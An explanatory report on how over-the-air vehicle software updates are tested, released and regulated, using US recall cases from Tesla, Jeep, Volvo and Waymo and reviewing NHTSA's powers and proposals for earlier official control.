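# Regulating over-the-air software updates to vehicles: official control of releases, minimum test periods and automatic disabling of driving features

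## What is an over-the-air update, and who decides when a car receives it?

An over-the-air (OTA) update is new vehicle software that arrives by wireless connection, without a visit to a workshop. A modern car can contain 100 to 150 small computers, called electronic control units, running up to 100 million lines of code, according to Bowden and Chandler (2024), in *Current Implementations of Over-the-Air Updates*. That code controls braking, steering and acceleration as well as music and maps. Until recently, changing any of it required a trip to the dealer. In April 2022, Toyota recalled up to 458,110 vehicles because a logic fault kept the stability control from activating, and dealers installed the new software. Two months earlier, Tesla had fixed a fault in windscreen defrosting by sending new software directly to the cars.

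Over-the-air updates let a manufacturer repair a fault across a whole fleet in days, but they can introduce one just as fast, and in some countries no authority has to approve them first. Three proposals respond to this. The first would have an authority decide when updates go out, the second would make manufacturers test each update for a minimum period before release, and the third would automatically switch off a driving feature after a safety problem. Each would give an official or a fixed rule a decision that the manufacturer usually makes, so it helps to know when in an update's life those decisions are made.

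### From code change to car

When an engineer changes the code that keeps a car in the centre of its lane, testing usually starts in simulation, and even that can take a long time. In a small-scale example, *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) tested lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. The tests used seven simulated vehicles, from a 1,055-kilogram city car to a 2,062-kilogram pickup, and 22 stretches of road. A run failed if the car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane or came within 20 metres of the vehicle in front. The 224 tests took about 59 hours.

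BMW has delivered over-the-air software updates to more than 10 million vehicles across several brands and model series. Because owners may decline an update, two cars of the same model can have different mixtures of old and new code, and testing every mixture is impractical. Bombarda and colleagues propose a method for choosing which tests to repeat. It saved up to 3.3 hours on average, but at the setting that saved the most time, it missed about a fifth of the tests that would have exposed a failure.

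Simulated cars also have no failing hardware or communication delays, so developers then test the software in real vehicles, on a closed track and on public roads, and return it to the simulator whenever they find a problem. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries and found no single threshold at which testing counts as sufficient. One interviewee described releasing software in phases, with a mileage target for each. Another stressed that it is hard to say how much road data proves a system mature. Two admitted that time and resources influence how much testing gets done. Nine interviews, mostly with people the researchers already knew or had worked with, can't establish how the whole industry behaves, but these practitioners had no agreed figure that lawmakers could use to set a minimum test period.

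Someone must then approve the update. At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, the company itself does this. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria for safety-relevant software updates and other major changes, with a steering committee and a Safety Board to oversee the decision. An earlier company paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), states that "Waymo will approve when it determines the ADS is ready", where ADS means the automated driving system. Approval is the most obvious point for an authority to intervene. It could ask for the test results, require a number of miles or weeks of testing, or withhold consent. It could also intervene earlier and inspect how the company tests, without judging any particular update.

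In a staged rollout, a cautious manufacturer sends approved software to a small share of cars first, and to the rest only if no problem appears. Tesla's summer 2026 release of a new version of FSD (Full Self-Driving, which despite the name is a driver-assistance system) roughly followed this pattern. At the end of June, Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 'Lite' rollout to HW3 cars* reported that the software was going first to an early-access group of influencers and drivers with high scores on Tesla's own safety rating. Roughly 4 million cars with an older computer had yet to receive it. EVANNEX's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite finally goes wide release*, which relied on data from vehicle-tracking services, reported that a later build appeared in a very small number of cars on 21 July and had reached about 18% of the older cars in the United States and Canada by 23 July.

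Drivers with high safety scores are not a random sample, and if they supervise the system better than most people do, a first stage with few reported problems is weaker evidence about other drivers. Tesla also chose the timing. Quartz reported that, while employees were still testing an earlier version, 14.3, chief executive Elon Musk said a wider release might come by the end of the week. An authority could also intervene at this point, by fixing the size of each stage or requiring a report before the next one begins.

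Inside the car, a communications unit downloads the package, verifies it and passes it to the right control units, which install it. Halder, Ghosal and Conti (2019), in *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles*, point out that a failed app update on a phone leaves the other apps working, whereas a car's control units depend on one another so heavily that a failed update can leave the car undriveable. This explains the conditions Bowden and Chandler list. For some updates, a 2022 Ford F-150 must be parked with its doors closed and its ignition and headlights off, and the owner must give permission. Other updates install while the car is moving, without permission. A 2022 BMW X5 must remain stationary for 20 minutes, and it will not drive if both the installation and the automatic recovery fail.

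Owners have some say over when their cars receive updates, and the law can give them more. A February 2025 notice from two Chinese authorities requires manufacturers to explain each update to the owner and get confirmation before installing it, according to *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

Rollback means returning cars to the previous software version after a faulty update. UN Regulation 156, the international rule on vehicle software updates, requires a car to recover by itself if an installation fails partway, as Zastrow (2021) of the car maker Stellantis explained. To roll back an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly, the manufacturer needs the old version ready for every variant of the car. In the laboratory trial in *An OpenSource CI/CD Pipeline for Variant-Rich Software-Defined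 Vehicles* (2025), researchers stored a separate rollback package for each of two test vehicles, and both vehicles fetched and installed the right one. Rollback is harder for a production fleet, which has many more variants, and it may also restore whatever defect the update had fixed.

Manufacturers have alternatives to rollback. In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, the legal scholar Smith observes that a manufacturer may have to decide very quickly whether to disable a defective feature, restrict it to a reduced mode, or leave it running until a fix is ready, and then how long to test the fix. Feature withdrawal means switching off a driving function across a whole fleet because of a safety problem. An authority could order it case by case, or a rule could trigger it automatically.

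### Four kinds of update

The rules depend on what an update is for. A **defect fix** repairs something unsafe and is normally part of a recall, the legal process by which a manufacturer reports and remedies a safety defect. The word "recall" misleads people because an over-the-air fix doesn't require them to bring the car anywhere, but an easy fix doesn't make the defect less serious. Smith argues that in the United States, a manufacturer that changes software to fix a safety problem is conducting a recall, however it delivers the change, and must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

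A **security patch** closes a hole that an attacker could use. It can also be a defect fix, as when Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers hacked a Jeep Cherokee and stopped it remotely on a highway. Security patches are more urgent than other updates. *zk-ScalHard* (Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues, 2026) puts the "zero-day vulnerability window", roughly the time defenders have before attackers exploit a flaw, at under 60 minutes, down from an average of 771 days. Even if that figure greatly overstates the danger for cars, a waiting period that makes sense for a new parking function could do harm if applied to a security patch.

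The third kind is the **new driving feature**, which changes what the car can do without repairing anything. The 2026 FSD release gave cars bought years earlier new parking and reversing abilities and a choice of speed profiles on city roads. This kind of update has the most new behaviour to test, and delaying it does the least harm, at least where the old software was already safe.

The last type of update is a **change that does not affect safety**, such as a new map or a redesigned menu. The OTA updates that Bowden and Chandler examined for the 2022 Subaru Outback changed only navigation and infotainment. According to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), such software needs less rigorous testing and reaches cars sooner than changes to a vehicle's core systems.

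Some updates are hard to place in a single category. In 2018 Tesla changed the braking of its Model 3 over the air after a poor review from Consumer Reports, whose later tests showed a distinct improvement on dry pavement. The update could be classed as a defect fix or as an improvement to brakes that were already good enough. Under US law this distinction determines whether the company has to conduct a recall, because a manufacturer need not recall a car to make a reasonably safe system safer. Abuelsamid (2019) notes in *Over-the-Air Updates Should Be Subject to Type Approval* that the full certification tests were not rerun, so nobody could be sure the car still met the braking standard. The manufacturer usually makes the first classification, so any scheme that treats the four kinds differently gives it a reason to choose the one with the most lenient rules. The Chinese notice addresses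 this by having officials inspect updates so that manufacturers don't use them to conceal defects.

### Who drives, and who checks the car

A driver-assistance system steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver stays responsible and must supervise. An automated driving system does the whole driving task, at least in some conditions, with no supervising driver. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is driver assistance, however much of the driving it does. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains that drivers using the version it approved may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be able to take over at once, while sensors check that they do. Waymo's driverless taxis use an automated driving system. The distinction matters for updates because a supervising driver may catch a mistake in new software, a safeguard that driverless cars lack. But a driver who has learned where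 the old version needed help may watch for the wrong mistakes just after an update.

The other distinction is who confirms that a vehicle meets the standards. Under self-certification, the American system, the manufacturer declares that it does and the regulator checks afterwards. Under type approval, the European system, an authority must approve a vehicle type or component before anyone sells or uses it. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year, so the procedure can handle volume, but it can be slow when the product is new. RDW examined and tested FSD Supervised for more than a year and a half before approving it for Dutch roads in 2026. By Bowden and Chandler's count, Ford alone releases between two and seven updates a month. No authority could examine each of those as thoroughly as RDW examined FSD Supervised, and most would not need it. The American system has exceptions, because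 states can require permits for driverless services. Waymo told another state regulator that California's motor vehicle department had approved a new vehicle model for its driverless fleet, though that decision concerned the vehicle and not a software update.

### The ladder of official control

The degree of official control over a release varies. In the weakest form, notification after release, the manufacturer sends the update and the authority learns of it later. The Drive reported that NHTSA asked Tesla to justify one update only after the company had sent it to cars. Owners can find out even later, because a recall notice may reach them well after the software has fixed the fault, according to a Bloomberg Law article.

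The next stricter arrangement is filing before release, in which the manufacturer registers the update with an authority but does not wait for consent. Under China's 2025 notice, a company may send an update that leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged as soon as it has completed the filing. The authority gets a record and a chance to ask questions, but it cannot veto the update.

Release approval gives the authority a veto, since an update may not go out without its consent. The same Chinese notice requires approval for some updates: a change to the main technical parameters needs a permit as well as a filing. One country can therefore use several levels of control, depending on what the update changes. Regulation 156 doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels because it centres on an audit of the manufacturer's system for managing updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*,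 from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes this approach.

The highest level is regulator-timed release, in which the authority decides when cars receive the software, or even sends it. A clear example from road vehicles is hard to find. Even in China, the manufacturer carries out the update after obtaining a permit.

Calls for approval are much easier to find. In September 2016 NHTSA invited comment on whether it should seek the power to approve automated vehicle technologies before they reached the market, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft, according to Fortune (2016). In 2019 Abuelsamid, an analyst who had spent much of his engineering career on brakes and stability control, argued for official vetting of OTA updates, but worried that existing approval procedures might be too slow for urgent ones. Neither idea would let an official choose the release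 date, so the manufacturer could still decide when to send an approved update, or whether to send it at all. Power over timing would let the authority delay an approved update until after a holiday weekend, or make a hesitant company release an urgent one.

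## What has happened when manufacturers released updates on their own authority?

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles and don't need federal consent to release an update, so the American record best shows what they do without that check. Most of the record comes from recall filings, in which a manufacturer tells NHTSA how many vehicles have a defect, what causes it and how the company will repair it, usually with a dated chronology. Manufacturers write these accounts themselves and have an interest in making their response look quick.

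Recall filings cover only the failures. Nobody publishes a count of the updates manufacturers send, so the failure rate per update can't be calculated. Since Ford alone sends several a month, the few bad updates described here may come from a total in the thousands. Some failures probably never enter the record. NHTSA is considering a petition that alleges Ford released a software patch for a known engine fault without a recall and without telling owners. Faults that a company's own tests caught before release are also missing, which makes it hard to judge how well those tests work.

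### Updates that created a hazard

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of what it then called FSD Beta to 11,704 cars whose owners had early access. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and emergency braking for no reason. Tesla explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). When a car woke from a low-power parked mode, two of its chips could stop communicating. The neural networks that interpret the camera video then ran less consistently and could assign a negative speed to other vehicles, which set off the brakes.

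Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On cars that had, it disabled the collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version of the software, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening and tested a fix overnight, and Tesla began sending it out on Monday morning. By Friday all but 17 of the cars had it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. It declared a recall on the Tuesday, after NHTSA told the company, according to InsideEVs, that an update fixing a safety defect requires a recall notice.

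The early-access group was already a first stage, and it kept the fault from reaching the rest of Tesla's customers. A smaller stage would probably have worked too, because many owners leave their cars overnight in the parked mode that triggered the fault, and a thousand cars would likely have produced complaints by Sunday lunchtime. A slightly longer test would probably also have caught the fault, provided that somebody parked the test cars, let them sleep and then drove them in traffic. An official reading Tesla's documents would have had little chance of spotting a lost connection between two chips. If the correction had also needed official consent, drivers would have waited longer with their emergency braking switched off.

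On 10 October 2025, owners of the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, installed an update for the car's Uconnect system, and some then reported error messages and sudden power loss on the road, according to the Cars.com article *24,000-Plus Jeep Wrangler 4xe PHEVs Recalled for Software Update Issue*. The Drive described the update as a routine patch to the telematics system, which handles the car's wireless communications, not its driving. After the patch, the telematics module could fail to communicate fully with the computer that controls the hybrid drive. That computer might then reset itself without warning while the car was moving.

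The manufacturer, FCA US, put the number of vehicles at 24,238 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). The first reports dated from Friday 10 October, before a long holiday weekend. The company's safety compliance office opened its investigation on Tuesday 14 October, and the same day NHTSA telephoned to say it had more than 200 complaints. Two days later the company concluded that a safety defect existed. By the time it filed the recall on 17 October, it had stopped the power loss by changing what it called a "backend policy", apparently a setting on its own servers. It knew of no accidents or injuries. The recall listing *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025) still described the permanent remedy as under development after FCA US had mailed interim letters to owners on 20 November.

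Release approval might well have let this update through. The manufacturer could reasonably have classified a telematics patch as a change that does not affect safety, and most schemes that grade updates by risk would approve such a change with little scrutiny. A staged rollout would have done better, depending on the size of the first stage. Two hundred complaints from 24,238 vehicles is a little under 1%. At that rate, a first stage of 1% of the fleet, or 242 cars, would have produced about two complaints to NHTSA in four days, which a busy company could overlook. A stage of 5% would have produced about ten. A few more days of testing would probably also have exposed the fault, as long as the test cars included the hybrid. The case also offers some support for regulator-timed release, or at least for a rule against sending updates on the eve of a holiday.

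Volvo's fault was much harder to find, and it came from a safety repair. In 2025 the company recalled 413,151 cars because the rear-view camera image might not appear in reverse. NHTSA later traced a brake defect to the over-the-air remedy for that recall. Volvo identified the faulty brake software as version 3.5.14, released on 25 April, in its first filing on the defect, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025). The fault could occur in a mode in which the car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator, called "B" in the hybrids and One Pedal Drive in the electric cars. If the car coasted downhill in this mode for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds without the driver touching the brake, pressing the brake pedal could produce no braking at all.

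Volvo received its first report on 13 May, according to an amended version of the same filing, but engineers could not reproduce the fault until 11 June. The company sent owners a safety notice the next day and launched the recall with a software remedy on 16 June, 52 days after the release. It first counted 14,014 cars, then corrected this to 11,469. It knew of three accidents, none causing injuries.

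Releasing the update to a small share of cars first would almost certainly have failed to catch this fault before the wider release. With all the affected cars on the road, the first report took 18 days. If reports arrive in proportion to the number of cars, a 5% stage would have taken about a year to produce one. This estimate is crude because it rests on a single event, but even if the true wait were several times shorter, it would still be longer than any manufacturer would accept between stages. The length of the test would not have mattered much either, because a year of driving in flat country would have missed a fault that two minutes on the right hill in the right mode would have revealed. Official approval might have helped if the examiner had asked why a camera repair included new brake software and which brake tests Volvo had repeated, but an examiner who accepted the update as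 a camera repair would have seen no reason to ask.

Tesla's "rolling stop" is the case in which approval would have made the clearest difference, because the company designed the behaviour on purpose. The function let a car pass through a stop sign without coming to a complete halt. Tesla released it to early-access drivers on 20 October 2020, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the function. The company met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss it and decided on 20 January to disable it, after it had run in early-access cars for 15 months. Testing would not have flagged the function as a fault, since it worked as intended, but an official with a veto could have blocked it after reading the description.

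### Repairs that may not have worked

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model with its Autopilot driver-assistance system, because the system's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA had been investigating since August 2021 and had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air update. According to the remedy text quoted by Teslarati, the update added checks when drivers switched on the steering function and when they used it away from controlled-access highways, and it eventually suspended drivers from using the function if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

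Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) listed 20 crashes since the update and cited concerns from the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA's investigators could find no difference between the warnings drivers received before and after the recall. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of trying "to do the least possible remedy".

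The 20 crashes are weak evidence on their own, because they came from a fleet of two million cars over several months and NHTSA gave no matching figure for the months before the update. The comparison of warnings is stronger evidence, and it could have been done before the release. If Tesla had needed consent, NHTSA could have run the same tests in December and refused a remedy that drivers could switch off. A staged rollout could also have helped, mainly by measuring the update's effect rather than by catching faults. If Tesla had updated a random tenth of the cars first, it could have compared how closely drivers watched the road with and without the new warnings. In its letter to the company, NHTSA asked how Tesla had used human behaviour to test the recall's effectiveness.

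Waymo's problem with school buses began with a software update and continued after the repair. Its automated driving system is designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, after this change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing and its stop arm was out.

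Waymo broadly deployed the release in mid-September. Its own monitoring identified the first known incident, which happened on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a company committee decided to send a correction outside the normal release schedule. The correction reached all 3,067 vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it filed a recall on 10 December. Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

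The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road. Waymo did not finish the rollout until 17 November, so some of the five cars may have been running the old software, but that cannot explain the later incidents. When NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into the repair on 6 November 2026, it stated that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and six of the recorded violations were in Atlanta (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La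 NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time and police do not see every violation.

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, described the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers may be a low standard. Testing the November software by itself could not have revealed this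 failure, because the error was the assistant's.

Waymo's August release already went through something like a staged rollout, with about four weeks between the release date and broad deployment, and the fault still got through. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so twelve citations over roughly seven weeks is about one for every 1.2 million miles. A test on public roads would have had to cover more than a million miles to produce one citation on average. It would also have had to run during the school year, since a car tested in July meets few school buses. Staged encounters with a school bus, on a closed track or in simulation, would have cost much less and had a better chance of catching the fault, whether the company or an official required them. But they would have had to include a case in which the software classified the car as blocking the bus.

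Software repairs installed by dealers have raised doubts too. In October 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into rear-view camera images that freeze in Ford Maverick pickups. Five owners complained that the image still froze after dealers had installed a software repair. Wireless delivery makes it harder to know which cars have which software. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) stepped up an investigation into how well Tesla's system detects when its cameras' view is impaired. Tesla had already updated the detection software, but investigators still needed to find out which cars had received the new version and which could run it.

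### Hazards removed over the air

The same freedom to release software lets manufacturers remove dangers quickly. Tesla corrected FSD Beta about a day and a half after the faulty release, and FCA US restored drive power to the Jeeps within a week without asking owners to visit a dealer. Both companies were fixing faults caused by their own updates, but the method works equally well on older faults. General Motors chose an over-the-air fix for almost 70,000 Chevrolet and Cadillac electric cars with a software fault that could cause brake failure, according to TechRadar's *General Motors issues recall for almost 70,000 EVs from Chevrolet and Cadillac*.

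Sometimes the quickest way to fix a faulty feature is to disable it. In August 2025 Volvo Trucks, a separate company from the car maker, recalled 2,487 lorries because a steering aid could malfunction and cause the driver to lose control. The company chose to disable the aid, over the air or at a dealer. The recall listing *Loss of steering control* (2025) gives a completion rate of 97%.

An update can also satisfy the regulator without a dispute. In early 2025 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner move the car by remote control, after reports of several collisions. It closed the case in April 2026. Goytia (2026) reported in *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* that the agency linked the feature only to low-speed incidents and judged Tesla's software changes sufficient for nearly 2.6 million vehicles. Requiring approval before each change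 would have added delay, which might have done little harm at low speeds. But delaying the fix for a brake fault like the one at General Motors would leave people driving cars that might not stop.

### How many cars receive the repair

Many owners never take a recalled car to the workshop. NHTSA found that 60% of the vehicles recalled by major manufacturers between 2014 and 2018 had been repaired by the fifth quarter of the recall. Tesla's Autopilot update reached 90% of the recalled cars by the first quarterly report and 98% by the fifth, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). At the end of 2025, two years after the recall began, 23,728 cars still lacked the update.

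Comparing Tesla's newer cars with a mixed fleet from a decade ago overstates the advantage of wireless delivery, so comparing recalls by one manufacturer is fairer. Volvo's brake update had reached 97% of the recalled cars in the third quarter of 2025, the first period reported in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026), and 99% by early 2026. In a Volvo recall of 1,357 cars with damaged seat-belt retractors, dealers made the repair in 77%, according to the recall listing *Damaged seat belt retractor* (2025). A Volvo recall for batteries that might short-circuit had reached 85% by its fifth report, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V179* (2026). These recalls differ in size and urgency, and the seat-belt figure may come from an earlier point in the repair campaign, but one would expect a wireless update to have the highest completion rate, as it does here.

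A wireless update still depends on the owner if the car needs their permission to install it. On 15 July 2025, a month after Volvo launched its brake recall, about 1,000 cars still had not downloaded the update. Volvo had advised owners not to drive until they installed it, and NHTSA issued an urgent public warning. Waymo did not have this problem because it owns every car in its fleet. To get an urgent repair into every car, a regulator would have to decide whether owners may refuse it, as well as when the manufacturer must send it.

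NHTSA officials told the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the number of over-the-air repairs is growing. In a January report, NHTSA (2025) classed every recall with an over-the-air remedy as high risk for monitoring, alongside those involving air bags. Manufacturers supply the completion figures, and the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, has criticised NHTSA for failing to verify them.

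Even an accurate completion rate counts only installations, and an installed repair may not work. Volvo's camera update, which had damaged the brakes, had reached 92% of the cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V282* (2026). On 23 December that year, Volvo recalled 413,151 cars, the same number as in the earlier recall, because the camera image might not appear (*Rearview camera image may not display/fmvss 111*, 2025).

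## What can US regulators do about an update, and what powers have been proposed?

NHTSA can't veto an over-the-air update, and manufacturers don't have to tell the agency about one in advance. Its powers concern defective vehicles, so in practice it uses them after the software is already in people's cars. Since 2016, regulators, engineers and scholars have proposed ways for officials to step in earlier, but Congress has enacted none of them.

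### What NHTSA can do after a release

The federal vehicle safety law dates from 1966, long before cars ran on software. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) took the view that software counts as "motor vehicle equipment", including updates sent after the sale. Some people who commented on the draft questioned this. If NHTSA is right, it can treat a bad update much as it would treat a bad tyre, by investigating, finding a safety defect and ordering the manufacturer to conduct a recall. It doesn't need a federal standard for the function in question. This matters because, when Abuelsamid looked at the rules in 2019, no specific US regulation governed how driver-assistance systems perform.

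NHTSA also does not have to explain why the software fails. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that the agency could find a defect based on a component's performance record alone. This helps with neural networks, because even their developers may struggle to explain why a car braked unnecessarily. But a performance record consists mostly of failures, so the power works best after something has gone wrong on the road.

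NHTSA builds that record from complaints, documents it can compel companies to provide, and crash reports. An order of June 2021 required companies to report crashes involving automated driving technology within a day of learning of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Designing a Regulatory Check on Autonomous Vehicles*. The Trump administration eased the order in 2025, but NHTSA still acts on the reports. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, describes the agency's investigation of Avride, opened on 6 May 2026 after vehicles using the company's automated driving system crashed in Texas while changing lanes or responding to vehicles and objects ahead. Investigators had reviewed footage and the company's own reports. Companies can only report crashes they know about, and after studying two fatal crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board,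 or NTSB (2026), listed manufacturers' poor awareness of reportable crashes among its concerns.

A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days. It must then file progress reports and send every owner a letter by first-class mail, according to Raviv, a former chief counsel at the agency. He counts five over-the-air recalls in 2020 and 24 in 2024, when they covered 6,769,773 vehicles, nearly a quarter of all the vehicles recalled that year. An update that only improves a vehicle carries none of these duties, but it can be hard to tell from a defect fix, so Raviv suggests that manufacturers consider treating doubtful cases as recalls.

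In every case described earlier where an update created a hazard, the manufacturer declared the recall itself, sometimes soon after hearing from NHTSA. The agency's power to order a recall probably explains some of this cooperation. NHTSA can also investigate whether a remedy works after its release, as it did with Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo's school-bus software. It opened the Tesla inquiry four months after the repair and the Waymo inquiry almost a year after. Meanwhile, people were relying on software that may not have worked.

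### The October 2021 letter to Tesla

An exchange in autumn 2021 shows how late NHTSA can learn of a change. In August the agency opened an investigation into Autopilot because Tesla cars kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. Morris (2021), in *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall*, reported 12 collisions with first responders' vehicles. In late September, without filing a recall, Tesla sent some cars an update meant to help Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, alert the driver and change the car's speed.

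On 12 October NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla's director of field quality. It asked for basic facts, including which models had received the update, why others could not, when Tesla had released each version and what incidents had prompted the work. It also asked for the dates of any releases in "shadow mode", in which software runs in the background without controlling the car. The deadline for a reply was 1 November, about five weeks after the update went out.

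NHTSA asked Tesla whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation. Answering yes would come close to admitting that the old software was defective and that the update was a recall remedy, but if Tesla answered no, it would have to explain what the update was for.

The agency also stated its rule that a manufacturer must file a recall notice whenever an over-the-air update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. NHTSA asked whether Tesla intended to file one and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. Morris reported that the agency had found Tesla should have issued a recall, which slightly overstates NHTSA's position. Koopman thought the agency clearly wanted a recall, according to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*.

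Tesla faced a fine of up to $22,992 per violation per day if it failed to answer, capped at about $115 million for a related series of violations. If NHTSA counted the failure as a single violation, the fines for a year would have totaled up to about $8.4 million, which a large car maker could easily afford. The government could also have gone to court to force an answer.

It's hard to tell how much the letter changed Tesla's behaviour. Two weeks later the company declared a recall over FSD Beta 10.3, three days after sending out the faulty update, but by then NHTSA had contacted it about that case as well. The investigation behind the letter led to the Autopilot recall only in December 2023, more than two years after Tesla sent the emergency-light update.

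A requirement to file before release would have given NHTSA the basic facts in September, with little burden on anyone. The agency was already investigating this kind of crash, so someone there would probably have noticed the filing. The case for requiring approval before release is weaker here because, if the update worked as described, each week of official review would have left drivers with software that was worse at detecting a parked fire engine at night.

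### Proposals for earlier control

NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) is still the fullest official discussion of earlier control. It dealt mainly with highly automated vehicles, which monitor the road themselves for at least part of a journey. Most of it was voluntary guidance, but in one part NHTSA set out powers it might need in future and asked for comments on them.

The most ambitious proposed power was pre-market approval, under which nobody could make or sell a highly automated vehicle until NHTSA had assessed its safety and approved it. Congress would have to ban unapproved vehicles and create an approval procedure. NHTSA acknowledged that existing standards covered very few of the new functions, so its staff would at first have to rely on engineering judgement, and manufacturers would find it hard to predict the outcome. It also said it would need much more money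 and staff. The Federal Aviation Administration told NHTSA that it deals with only a few manufacturers and rarely has to approve an entirely new airliner, whereas car makers bring out new models every year.

A milder, hybrid version would have kept self-certification for everything the standards already covered. NHTSA, or an outside expert under its supervision, would have approved only the remaining features. Those features could then move to self-certification as the agency wrote standards for them. The federal office for hazardous materials already uses a similar system, in which companies self-certify much of what they ship but need official approval before shipping explosives.

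Both versions concern the vehicle as sold, but a manufacturer could change an approved car's behaviour a month later. NHTSA therefore discussed updates separately, noting that manufacturers certify a vehicle when they build it and that later software could affect the basis for that certification. *U.S. DOT/NHTSA Issues Federal Highly Automated Vehicle Policy* (2016), a summary by the law firm Dykema, listed control of these changes among the powers that would require an amendment to the statute. But NHTSA wrote in the policy that it already had authority over the safety of software changes after sale, and that it might need new rules for certifying and checking them. *AV Policy Section IV*, NHTSA's fact sheet on the same proposals, mentions only clarifying that authority. If NHTSA read the law correctly, it could write at least some rules for updates without waiting for Congress. It suggested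 simulation as one way to assess an update's effect on a vehicle, but it did not propose that manufacturers wait for its consent.

Under the policy, NHTSA would also ask companies for a safety assessment four months before they began testing on public roads. The assessment would cover 15 topics, such as cybersecurity and how the system detects objects. Dykema notes that a significant update would call for a new assessment. However, participation was voluntary.

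Another proposal that bears on updates, cease-and-desist power, would have let the government order immediate action against an "imminent hazard" of death or injury. NHTSA would need a new statute to get this power. It thought manufacturers should first have a chance at an expedited review, which would slow the process somewhat. The power would have added little in the FSD Beta and Jeep cases, because both companies acted within days. It would matter more if a manufacturer disputed the danger and left a feature running during the dispute.

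Abuelsamid made his case for type approval three years later, from an engineer's point of view. Engineers always want to keep improving a product, he wrote. Companies had a strong reason to stop when a change meant bringing every car to a dealer at the manufacturer's expense. Over-the-air updates removed that restraint, and without good process controls a new version can break something that used to work. He said Autopilot had received more updates than any other driver-assistance system since 2015, and that owners had complained about many of them. He wanted manufacturers and regulators to work out the rules together, but did not say who would decide which updates were urgent.

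The scholar Amin Yacoub would go further. According to The Regulatory Review, he argues that Congress should let NHTSA examine all new vehicle technology before the public can buy it, as regulators already do with medicines and broadcasting equipment. He says the unknown risks of a new driving feature are a reason to examine it first, even if it is not as plainly dangerous as a faulty drug. His proposal would presumably cover an update that gave cars a new ability. It is less clear whether it would cover a new version of a feature that NHTSA had already approved, and most updates to driving software revise existing features.

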